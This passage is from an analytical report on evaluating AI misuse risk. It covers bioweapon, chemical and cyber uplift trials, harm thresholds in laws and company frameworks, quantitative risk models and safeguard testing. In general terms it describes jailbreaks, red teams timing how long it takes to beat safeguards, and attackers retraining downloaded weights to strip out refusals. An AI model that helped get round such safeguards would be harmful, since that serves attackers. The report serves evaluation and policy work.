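The table makes the baselines look more alike than they are, because "access to the internet" covers both people who know which paper to read and people who don't. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, the organizers gave everyone the published paper that described the key method, and the people without AI scored 58 percent while those with it scored 53. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because the paper already gave people the method that the AI would otherwise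 have found for them. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If their explanation is right, the model gives little help on this task to an attacker who already knows which paper to read, but may help one who doesn't a lot.

Organizers now also have to work to keep AI out of the comparison group. Hong and colleagues blocked it on every device and across the network, and four people in the comparison group still admitted to using it occasionally. Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to use a version of Google search without AI summaries. Almost no attacker in 2026 faces those restrictions. Trials like these measure what AI as a whole has added, which is what Google DeepMind's threshold concerns. Meta's threshold is closer to what one new model adds to the models people already have,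 which these trials don't measure.

A developer would need a third group, using last year's models, to measure both the gain over no AI and the gain over those models in one trial. This costs much more, because the third group would need as many people as each of the other two even if the two gains were equally large. The gain from one generation of models to the next is probably smaller than the gain over no AI, so all three groups would have to be larger.

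### Amazon's trial, one criterion at a time

In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues wanted to specify as many of these choices as possible in writing. They call these threshold exceedance criteria and divide them into three groups, covering who takes part, what the threat includes, and how to judge the model.

The trials defined the actor by participants' education in each domain. Participants in the chemical trial had to have completed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a major or minor. The nuclear trial had no minimum, and participants could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. More than 2,000 people registered to take part.

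The threat criteria define a chain of stages. Chemical and biological weapons have eight, from choosing the type of weapon to getting past defenses. The organizers filled in the first three by assigning a weapon and a target. Each participant played a character with a life story and a budget ($7,500 for a lone attacker, $75,000 for the nuclear smuggler) and had six hours to plan the remaining stages.

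Each trial had three groups. One wrote a plan with a search engine, another wrote one with the model, and the third wrote one with a search engine and then came back for four hours to revise it with the model. Gupta and colleagues call the benefit of starting with the model "generative" uplift and the benefit of revising with it "revisionist" uplift. Technical experts estimated that radiological plans written with the model had a 28 percent chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17 percent for revised plans. In at least one domain the two effects were significant and went in opposite directions, so a trial with only one of the two model groups could have led to the wrong conclusion.

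At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or policing graded each plan, after staff had removed phrases such as "the LLM told me". The core criterion is the 10 percent rule for material uplift, which must hold in both comparisons. A model counts as giving uplift overall only if it also meets the other three criteria, on expert-level instruction, technical instruction and reliability.

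Only the radiological result met all four criteria. In the other domains, the model met the criterion for expert-level instruction but did not make beginners' plans materially better, so a company that tests only the instruction will raise many more alarms than one that also tests the plans.

### What the rules let through

The requirement of a 10-percentage-point rise excludes large relative gains when the baseline is near zero. In the biological trial, the technical experts put the average chance that a model-assisted plan would deliver the weapon at 7 percent. Even if plans made without the model had no chance, the rise would be only 7 points. A sevenfold rise from 1 percent would not meet the requirement either. For rare disasters, a company probably needs a threshold for the ratio as well.

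Splitting the plan into stages to describe the pathway more precisely also makes it harder to detect help at any single stage. A chemical or biological plan with five graded stages gets 29 separate scores. If the correction for multiple comparisons covers all of them, each score has to meet a significance threshold of about 0.2 percent instead of 5 percent.

At the other extreme, the criterion for technical instruction is so easy to meet that it tells us almost nothing. A program counts a conversation as instruction if any one reply contains both a word from a list of instructional terms, such as "steps", and a word from a list of scientific terms, such as "gram". A bread recipe would pass, and so might a refusal that used both words. Gupta and colleagues wanted to avoid missing real instruction, and they did, since between 96 and 98 percent of cases passed in every domain against a threshold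 of 70. But the method doesn't check whether the instruction was correct.

The reliability criterion takes its thresholds from past plots and nuclear thefts, which has the advantage that nobody at the company chose the numbers. But it also sets the lowest thresholds where past attackers succeeded least often. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 ended in the use of a weapon, so a chemical plan needed an estimated 55 percent chance of delivery. The radiological threshold was 7 percent. It rests on only three successes, but the model's 23 percent is above the whole plausible range for that rate, about 1.5 to 19.5 percent, so the uncertainty doesn't change the result.

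The records probably overstate how often plots succeed, since police and journalists notice nearly every attack but miss some abandoned plans. That would make the bars too high. A larger problem is that the criterion uses only the plans made with the model. If plans made with a search engine also beat 7 percent, the model would meet the criterion without making anyone more reliable.

Gupta and colleagues set a second bar, for the chance of at least 100 casualties. The paper uses the lower of the two panels' average estimates, and on that basis the chemical and radiological plans pass and the biological ones fail. If it had used the terrorism and policing specialists' estimates, which were around 20 percent in each domain, all three sets of plans would have passed. A company that is more worried about missing a danger than about a false alarm would use the higher estimate.

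The technical experts' chemical estimates are also odd. They put the chances of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties both at 11 percent, which implies that nearly every attack that went ahead would hurt at least 100 people. In the historical records, 11 of the 214 chemical attacks did. Attacks aimed at a crowd should reach that threshold more often, but probably not 20 times as often.

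The meaning of "casualty" also varies within the paper. The general criterion requires at least 100 casualties, but the goal was 100 serious infections in the biological scenario and 100 people exposed to dangerous radiation in the radiological one. People can be exposed without becoming the kind of casualties counted in the historical records, so the domain with the clearest uplift may have had the easiest goal.

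### Who and what the trial left out

Gupta and colleagues exclude people with no scientific training because they could not act on the model's advice, and skilled people because they could plan an attack without it. Both reasons assume an answer to the question the trial is meant to investigate. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought the model helped users most in the subjects they knew least about, although one warned that users may just not notice errors in those subjects. Zhang and colleagues' participants included people who had studied English and philosophy.

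The paper also argues that including skilled people would inflate the measured effect. This is unlikely in a randomized trial, because skilled people would be in both groups and would raise both scores. If they gained nothing from the model, including them would shrink the average effect. A better reason to exclude them is that Amazon's threshold concerns non-experts, so a trial of that threshold should recruit non-experts. Such a trial provides no evidence about anyone else. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and a trial limited to people with at most one unfinished degree could not have detected that. Records of real misuse are needed to determine whether the people who misuse AI are mostly beginners.

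The organizers assigned the weapon and the target, which made the plans easy to compare but removed the stages at which a person decides what to attempt. Anthropic's experts called Mythos 5.1 very strong at choosing scenarios. If Amazon's model had the same strength, the trial could not have detected it. The trial also tested only one scenario in each domain, so the finding of "no material biological uplift" applies only to one weapon and one kind of target.

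Amazon's threshold compares the model with publicly available research and tools, which by 2026 included other companies' chatbots, but the trial's comparison group had a search engine rather than chatbots. The trial therefore probably overstates what the model adds to what was publicly available. No group spent four more hours revising a plan without the model, so the gain from revision includes the gain from extra time. In Anthropic's virology trials, extra time alone improved the comparison group's work. The lack of such a group can't by itself produce a false verdict of material uplift, because the rule also requires a gain among people who started with the model.

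Several details in the paper don't agree with one another:

- The sizes of the groups add up to 531, not 527. Because one group in each domain wrote two versions, the experts must have graded roughly 700 plans.
- The paper counts 67 experts but lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, which makes 78. The total works if the same 11 people graded the radiological and nuclear plans.
- Material uplift is criterion C0 in one place and C4 in another, and reliability is both C3 and C6. A note gives 70 percent as the threshold for C3, but that number belongs to the keyword test. A reader who trusted the note would conclude that no domain came close to being reliable.
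- The paper defines its "evasion likelihood" score as the chance that security forces stop the plot. Unless the analysts reversed it, a plan that was more likely to get its author caught would count as uplift.
- The rule requires both kinds of uplift, but the text describes the radiological finding only as generative uplift.

The last of these matters most, because the only positive verdict depends on it. The others are slips that a careful reader can mostly correct. If a company had published only "no material uplift in three of four domains", readers would have had nothing to check.

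Nobody carried out the plans, so the verdicts rest on the experts' guesses. The experts were told to forgive brief plans if they felt fairly sure the writer could have added the details with more time. Language models are especially good at supplying detail quickly, so this instruction may have hidden part of the model's help.

The laboratory trial gives some idea of how far off such guesses can be. Its planners expected beginners with AI to finish the central tasks about eight times as often as they actually did, and forecasters expected about five times as often. For growing cells, the error went the other way, and beginners without AI did much better than expected. Amazon's graders could be checked safely in the same way. They would estimate how likely beginners' plans for a harmless laboratory task were to succeed, and the beginners would then carry out the plans.

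## Risk models and expert estimates: setting the level of harm

Even if Amazon's graders had judged every plan perfectly, the company would have learned only how much more often an attack would succeed. The harm level determines whether five extra successes in a hundred attempts are too many. It needs a unit, usually people or money.

### Harm levels in laws and company documents

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to assess "catastrophic" risks. Anterola and colleagues, who measured companies' thresholds against the law, describe these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They give the same two figures for New York's RAISE Act.

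The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four kinds of risk (CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and gives no figure for any of them. Developers who sign it promise to model these risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the code does not define the phrase and that there is no consensus on what would qualify.

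Companies' definitions vary more than legal ones. The xAI figures below come from the Berkeley review of cyber thresholds by Jackson and colleagues.

| | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure |
| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
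| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Severe scale" | "Severe scale" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (May 2026) | Damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No figure |

A definition that sets thresholds in both casualties and dollars implies a dollar value for a life. SB 53's two thresholds are equal if each death or serious injury counts as $20 million. xAI's definition implies $10 million per death, and OpenAI's implies about $100 million. Probably nobody chose these values, but a developer who converts all harm into dollars has to choose one. Anterola and colleagues measure harm in dollars for cyberattacks and in casualties for biology, partly because converting between the two would add another number for people to dispute.

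Neither the laws nor the companies' frameworks limit how likely such harm may be. By contrast, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate that this equals one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. An aircraft designer can compare a new part's expected failure rate with that limit.

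### How the harm level changes the test

An attack on one building can kill 50 people, so an evaluator who sets the level of harm there has to consider lone actors and weapons that have been used before. Hardly any lone actor could do as much damage as COVID-19. An evaluator who sets the level there can drop most pathways and concentrate on well-funded teams and the stage of designing a new weapon, which changes whom she recruits for her trial and what questions she writes. Amazon's trial used a floor of 100 casualties, close to the California end of the scale.

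Anterola and colleagues focused the biological part of their work on mass-casualty attacks because the companies' thresholds concern attacks of that scale. They concede that a trigger at that level would miss attacks that are orders of magnitude smaller but already covered by SB 53. A developer subject to the law therefore also needs a test at the lower level.

An actor who can't kill 50 people by some route can't kill 5,000 by the same route, so failure at the lower level implies failure at the higher one, though success at the lower level is only weak evidence about the higher one. The inference from failure holds only if both attacks use the same route, because a team that fails at a small chemical attack may still be capable of a different kind of attack.

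### Attempts, success and harm

Risk analysts combine the harm level with the other parts of a threat model by multiplying:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. The risk that an AI system adds is this product with the system minus the same product without it.

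Suppose two groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, and an AI model raises their chance of success from 0.5 to 1 percent. Expected deaths rise from 2 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 10 a year to 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20, so the model adds 10 deaths a year. If a successful attack would kill only 50 people, the model adds 0.5 deaths a year. A trial would show the same doubling in the chance of success in both cases.

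The formula can also be used backward, to get a pass mark from a tolerable level of harm. If a government would tolerate one added death a year, the success rate could rise by 1 percentage point when a successful attack kills 50 people, but by only 0.05 points when it kills 1,000. With the usual error rates, a trial would need about 1,550 people per group to detect the first rise and about 330,000 to detect the second. The second trial is too large to run, so evaluators instead test a single bottleneck, where success is more common. They then need a way to estimate the effect on the whole attack from that result.

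Trials also don't measure N, the number of attempts each year. If the model encouraged two more groups a year to try, the 1,000-death example would have four attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, or 40 expected deaths. The model would then add 30 expected deaths a year instead of 10, and a trial of any size would measure only the effect on each attempt's chance of success, leaving out the 20 deaths from the extra attempts.

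An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Ten accidents a year that kill one person each have the same expected harm as a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000. Lawmakers who count harm from a single incident evidently care about the difference. A developer can address both concerns by also reporting the yearly chance of an incident above the harm level, which in the example rises from about 1 percent to about 2 percent.

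### From a test score to a yearly figure

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, propose a method with six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. They combine types of actor, target and attack. Their cyber lists produce 560 combinations, so they drop the unrealistic ones and keep those that history, or AI's likely effects, make important.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a success.
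3. Estimate all of these for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators, usually benchmarks, that bear on each estimate.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of yearly damage.

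The fifth step links test results to real-world risk. For example, an expert might have to estimate how likely a crime group is to develop a certain type of malware if a particular coding task is the hardest one its AI model can reliably solve. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. One scenario can take them a month of part-time work.

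The second step requires deciding how much detail is enough. Small steps are easier to estimate and match with a benchmark. But an expert may be able to judge whether a government's hackers would get into a network without being able to list every way in. If she has to estimate each way separately, she will forget some. Two experts may also picture different attacks, and then the product of their estimates describes neither attack. Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step when an expert can estimate it, and leave it whole when listing the possible routes would introduce more error than it removes.

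To check the third step, they falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This shows that he would notice a badly wrong number, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

The third step will also get harder. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop report that as attackers adopt AI in ways nobody can see, data on attacks made without AI will become scarce, and researchers may have to run trials to get a baseline.

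Some researchers estimate cost instead of probability. In a 2025 study described by Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources, then asked how much cheaper AI makes that step. Two teams that agreed on the costs could use this definition to get the same list of bottlenecks.

### How far apart the experts were

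*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyber scenarios. Nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, and AI models simulating experts gave the estimates for the rest. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk.

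The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 1. Their estimates also diverged more as the benchmark task got harder, so they agreed least about the strongest models, which developers most need to know about. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

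The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but the simulated experts often predicted less uplift on quantities and a lower total risk. They were also less uncertain, which doesn't show that they were more accurate, because the same kind of AI model produced all of their answers and could repeat one mistake many times.

The method depends on benchmarks that the best models can't yet complete. One of the two benchmarks in the study was Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. By July 2026 models scored about 93 percent on it, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as saturated. The experts' scale ends at a model that can do every task, so a risk estimate based on Cybench will be about the same for every later model, however much stronger it is.

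### Cyber: a figure with a very wide range

Anterola and colleagues used the expected-harm formula to estimate what public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would cost. They used their own illustrative values rather than running an expert study. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10 percent more with it. They assumed that 60 percent of the 5,000 extra attempts would succeed, which is the model's success rate on the 32-step simulated attack. At $4 million per successful attack, the added harm is $12 billion a year. Ten such pathways add up to $67.9 billion.

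The total depends heavily on the inputs, as the published values let anyone check:

- It scales with the estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage. Across that estimate's plausible range, it runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.
- The model counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers also got the higher success rates that it gives to new ones, the total would be about $164 billion.
- It leaves out defenders' use of AI. If that cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.
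- Anterola and colleagues also estimated the 60 percent success rate in a second way, by multiplying step-by-step probabilities from the ransomware scenario in Murray and colleagues' study. This gave 8.4 percent, about a seventh as much. With that rate, the total would be about $52 billion.

The sevenfold gap probably arose because the simulated network had nobody defending it, while the step-by-step figures were for a real company. The two attacks also had different goals, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

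All of these totals are far above $1 billion, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that the harm from public access to such a model exceeds the level in SB 53. But the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs adds up a year of mostly small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the $1 billion as a rough reference.

Only two of their ten pathways, both attacks on a national scale, have average damage of $1 billion or more per success. On their assumptions, the model would cause one extra success of that kind about every 380 years. That rate is probably too low, because some ransomware attacks cost far more than the average and the assumed success rates are for a model weaker than GPT-6 Astra. Even so, the choice between counting a year's crimes and counting single disasters changes the answer more than all the other uncertainties together. It also changes what an evaluator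 should study, which is phishing and cheap ransomware for the yearly sum and attacks on power grids for the single disaster. SB 53 does not specify whether once in 380 years is too often.

### Biology: no outcomes to check against

Anterola and colleagues gave no figure for biology because they had no data to check one against. In cybercrime, breach reports and surveys of victims show roughly how many attempts there are, how many succeed and what they cost, so a bad estimate will eventually conflict with the data. Successful sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that estimates of all three are guesses.

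Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. If no attack of a given size has happened in 60 years, the true rate is probably below one every 20 years. But rates of one every 100 years and one every 10,000 years would both fit that record.

Anterola and colleagues list other gaps. No single test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover the whole pathway. Trials with people come closest, but companies run them differently and outsiders can't repeat them. No published study has experts estimate how much AI helps at each stage compared with a fixed baseline, and no test covers delivery, the last hands-on stage.

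They do describe the trigger they would use if they had this evidence. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The trigger would fire if, for example, the chance of success doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, so a 10 percent chance that the model doubles an attacker's chance of success would be enough. Most of the help would also have to come at the hands-on stages rather than in planning, where models already score near the top of the tests.

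That last condition doesn't follow from their formula. Suppose attackers plan well half the time, and good planners then complete the hands-on stages once in 1,000 attempts. The overall chance of success is 1 in 2,000. A model that ensures attackers always plan well raises it to 1 in 1,000, which doubles the expected deaths, just as doubling success in the laboratory would. Ignoring help with planning is reasonable only if attackers could already plan well without AI, which someone would also have to estimate.

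The formula also assumes a single chain of stages, so it underestimates the chance of success if attackers have other routes around a difficult stage.

### Networks of causes

In their Berkeley review, Jackson and colleagues propose a different structure for cyber thresholds, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which an arrow from one to another means the first affects the chances of the second. When there is new evidence about one quantity, a program updates all the others. Their example is phishing, and the last quantity in the diagram is the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. They draw the diagram and collect evidence for it but don't calculate a risk.

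They cite a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues in which people clicked on 54 percent of personalized AI-written phishing emails, about the same as for emails by human experts, and on 12 percent of ordinary ones. Suppose that 20 percent of phishing emails are of expert quality, and that a mail filter lets through half of those and a fifth of the rest (these three numbers are invented). Employees then click on about 7 percent of all phishing emails sent. If AI raises the expert share to 80 percent, they click on 22 percent. In the same study, an AI detector caught 97 percent of phishing emails without a false alarm. With a detector that good, the click rate drops from 22 percent to about 1 percent. A threshold for how well a model writes would treat these two cases alike.

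A network like this quickly becomes hard to fill in. A quantity with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, and experts have to supply most of them. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. The assumption can greatly change the estimate. If an attack has seven steps and the attacker has a 70 percent chance at each, he succeeds about 8 percent of the time when the steps are independent, but 70 percent of the time when one skill decides all seven.

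### Using the estimates

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

The cyber figures support this advice. A company deciding whether to release a model based on a total somewhere between $13.6 billion and $164 billion could easily find a reason to prefer one end of the range. If it uses the estimate earlier, to set a capability threshold, it has to choose a figure before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can later check whether the model crossed the threshold.

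The uncertainty remains, but it moves into the threshold, where it is harder to see. It is also unclear whether anyone has yet followed the advice fully. Anterola and colleagues say they have, but their cyber trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures, so the estimate gave them a reason to care about the threshold but didn't determine where they set it.

Estimates could reasonably play a more direct part when every plausible estimate leads to the same decision. All the yearly totals for cybercrime are above $10 billion, so a government with a limit of $1 billion of added crime a year could act without a better estimate. In biology, plausible rates differ a hundredfold, so a release decision based on expected deaths would depend on who chose the rate.

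Readers can examine how a figure such as $67.9 billion was calculated, as the list of alternative totals shows, but they can't do that with "severe scale". The figure does look far more exact than it is, and some people worry that numbers like these are worse than vague words because readers forget how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers also make predictions easier to test. If a risk model implies that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, the model has to be revised, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong.

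A single number with no range is probably worse than a vague word if a company compares it with a limit and considers nothing else. Broad bands are a middle way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, in which officials place threats from pandemics to cyberattacks in broad bands of likelihood and impact. For cyber harm, a band from $10 billion to $200 billion would include every total above without implying that the estimates are accurate to three digits.

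A harm level is a choice rather than an estimate, so the worry about false precision doesn't apply to it. California's lawmakers didn't need to measure anything before they wrote "more than 50". Google DeepMind could likewise replace "severe scale" with a number of deaths without learning anything new about its models, and its evaluators would then know which attacks to test for.

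## Tests under stated conditions: model access and safeguards

If Google DeepMind replaced "severe scale" with a number of deaths, its evaluators would know which attacks to test for, but they would still have to choose which version of the model to test, because an attacker's chances of success depend on which version he can reach. Developers usually have several. The public version has filters, approved customers may get one with fewer, and the company's own testers use one that refuses almost nothing.

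### One result, five kinds of access

Suppose that 10 percent of beginners complete a dangerous stage with an internet search, and 40 percent complete it with a model that never refuses. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented.)

An attacker who uses a filtered public service has to get past its refusals, filters and account checks. If 5 percent of attackers manage this and succeed 40 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 10 percent of the time, as they would with a search, the average success rate is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 40, or 11.5 percent.

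A vetted account has fewer filters but is harder to get. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 this way. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, it has the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as the public Claude Fable 5. In its 2024 plans for this kind of access, Anthropic proposed to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their work was. If the company wrongly admits one in 200 malicious applicants, their average success rate is only 10.15 percent, but the one admitted has the full 40 percent. The risk then depends on the approval process, which a test of the model doesn't examine.

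Anyone who can download the weights can remove the refusals and train the model further. For a skilled attacker, 40 percent is probably a minimum.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same abilities as a customer, so the evaluator has to describe a thief instead of a customer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats theft separately from misuse by customers. For known weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, and for novel weapons, security that would stop even well-resourced attackers.

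Inside access covers staff, contractors and outside testers. Anthropic notes that its internal tools are less restricted than its products. Its recommendations mention malicious employees, including the chief executive, only under the threshold for automated research and not under the weapons thresholds. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, after incidents in such organizations' test environments. Every test with safeguards off increases the number of people who can use the least restricted version.

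| Access | What the attacker has to get past | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered public service | Refusals, filters, account checks, monitoring | The released service, with testers trying to beat its safeguards |
| Vetted account | The approval process | The approved customers' version, and the approval process |
| Downloadable weights | A lack of skill, data or computing power | A copy that testers have trained to be as dangerous as they can make it |
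| Stolen weights | The company's security | The same copy, and the security |
| Inside access | Hiring checks and internal controls | The least restricted version that staff or contractors can reach |

### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

Absolute risk is the risk from the model itself, so the evaluator measures it with safeguards off. In the example, the model raises the success rate from 10 to 40 percent, an uplift of 30 percentage points. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the tools attackers can already get. If 32 percent of beginners succeed with a rival's downloadable model, the marginal uplift is 8 points. Residual risk is what remains with the safeguards on, which is 1.5 points for the public service. Gekker and colleagues assume that nobody gets around the safeguards, which would make the residual risk zero here. To get the real figure, a developer has to find out how many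 attackers get around them.

Not all companies define these terms the same way. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defines absolute risk as the level across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Those practices include safeguards, so if every developer in the example had the same filters, the absolute risk would be 1.5 points instead of 30. The report defines marginal risk as the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems. In the example, the 5 percent of attackers who get past the filters would succeed 40 percent of the time, and the rest would turn to the rival's model and succeed 32 percent of the time. The overall success rate would be 32.4 percent, so the marginal risk would be 0.4 points.

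One trial can therefore yield figures of 30, 8, 1.5 or 0.4 points, all correctly calculated. Someone who reads that a model's "absolute risk is low" needs to know whether the company counted its filters. Marginal risk can also mislead when two companies release equally capable models without safeguards. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero because the other's model exists, even though beginners succeed four times as often as they would without either model. Anthropic's industry-wide figure is useful because it would capture this increase.

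Evaluators often start with the safeguards off because, if a model clearly fails without them, that result covers almost every kind of access. AISI did this on its hardest cyber range, where the models also started from a machine inside the network. But the result still depends on how much the attacker can use the model. Anterola and colleagues report that models did up to 59 percent better on the 32-step simulated attack when they could process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million, and the gains had not leveled off. A model that fails every time at 100 million might therefore succeed with more. A customer may reach a usage limit, while someone with the model's weights can continue for as long as they can pay for the computers.

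### Testing what a stranger could do with the files

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested an unusually well-defined access condition, in which a malicious person downloads the model and makes it as dangerous as they can. Its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, then ran the company's usual tests on them. On absolute risk, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the copies did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. On marginal risk, it reports that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other downloadable models, but didn't substantially advance the frontier.

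The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance because METR, which reviewed the method before the release, described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert mark on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the verdict on gpt-oss could depend heavily on that one test. After METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated models' performance. It fixed the test and reran every model.

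OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days and that would improve the tests or draw out more of the model's ability. METR made 17 suggestions, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted in its model card, while METR's table adds up to eight. Two of the urgent suggestions concerned the access condition. METR wanted OpenAI to state how much computing power, expertise and data the assumed attacker had, and OpenAI did so. METR also wanted to know which of the model's failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability. The difference matters for downloadable weights because an attacker can train away a refusal. OpenAI published results for a copy trained only to stop refusing.

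OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who knows machine learning, has strong infrastructure for further training and a large computing budget, and can collect data in the relevant field. METR points out that OpenAI didn't ask it to consider anyone with more resources, and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes its own version. The start-up may have no bad intentions, but an attacker with few resources could download its version and get abilities he could not have produced himself. The risk therefore depends on everyone who improves the model before it is misused, but OpenAI's assumption covers only the attacker. The assumption will also become less accurate over time, because training gets cheaper and the model's files remain available.

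The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, but also said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft that was relevant to this point. Outsiders could therefore learn very little about what result would have stopped the release, though they could learn a good deal about the assumed attacker.

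### A multiplier for release conditions

Anterola and colleagues try to put all kinds of access on one scale. They take the expected yearly harm from a model on an open public service and multiply it by a number for the way the company actually releases it:

harm under a release condition = s × harm under public access

The multiplier s is 1 for the public service, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for downloadable weights, which people can copy, retrain and build into automated tools. With the central estimate of $67.9 billion a year, a company needs an s of about 1.5 percent to stay below $1 billion and about 0.74 percent to stay below $500 million. For the $1 billion limit, the required s would be 7.4 percent at the low end of the range for worldwide cybercrime damage and 0.74 percent at the high end.

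These targets show how good a vetted-access program would have to be. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the harm gets through because the company approves the wrong people, 0.5 percent through stolen accounts, and 1 percent through tricks that beat the remaining filters. Together these make 2 percent, or about $1.4 billion.

A single multiplier also doesn't show which attackers get through. Phishing and other common crimes account for 73 percent of the $67.9 billion. A vetting process that stopped all of those criminals but no skilled gang or government would still leave about $18 billion, or 27 percent. To reach 1.5 percent, the company would also have to stop nearly all the skilled groups, which are the most able to set up a convincing front company.

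Anterola and colleagues have very little support for their values of s, which they call "uncited author priors", meaning their own guesses. A real estimate would need data on how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often attackers beat the filters or take over accounts, and how secure the weights are. They doubt that public data exist for all of these. Their central estimate still puts vetted access under $1 billion, which implies that vetting removes more than 98 percent of the added harm. Nobody has shown that any company's vetting does this. They rely only on the claim that open public access exceeds $1 billion, which does not depend on s.

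### Safeguard tests have an assumed attacker too

A filter that stops a casual attacker may not stop a funded team, so a test of safeguards needs to specify its own threat actor. Under the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, a developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand, then collects evidence that they do, and plans further checks after release.

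*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which a red team measures how much effort it takes to get past an AI assistant's safeguards. The developer uses the result to estimate how much that effort would discourage attackers. If the red team needs 60 hours, the result is reassuring about someone who would give up after a weekend, but it is weak evidence about a team that can work for a year. The result also stops applying if somebody posts a working method online, because everyone else can then copy it in minutes. For that reason, Anthropic searches for widely available methods of this kind.

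Anthropic is most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", methods that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. This focus fits beginners, who need help at many stages, better than specialists, who may need only one answer. Mowshowitz objects that a single exchange could be enough for an attacker with one remaining bottleneck. Anthropic thinks sustained use adds more risk than a single exchange, which is probably true for beginners. If a safeguard passes a test based on universal jailbreaks, that is therefore decent evidence about untrained people seeking known weapons and weaker evidence about expert teams.

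The results also depend on who attacks the safeguards. Mowshowitz concluded from the August risk report that AISI was much better than Anthropic's other channels at finding new jailbreaks, and he doubted that AISI was close to the best possible. A company that relied only on its own testers would have overestimated its filters.

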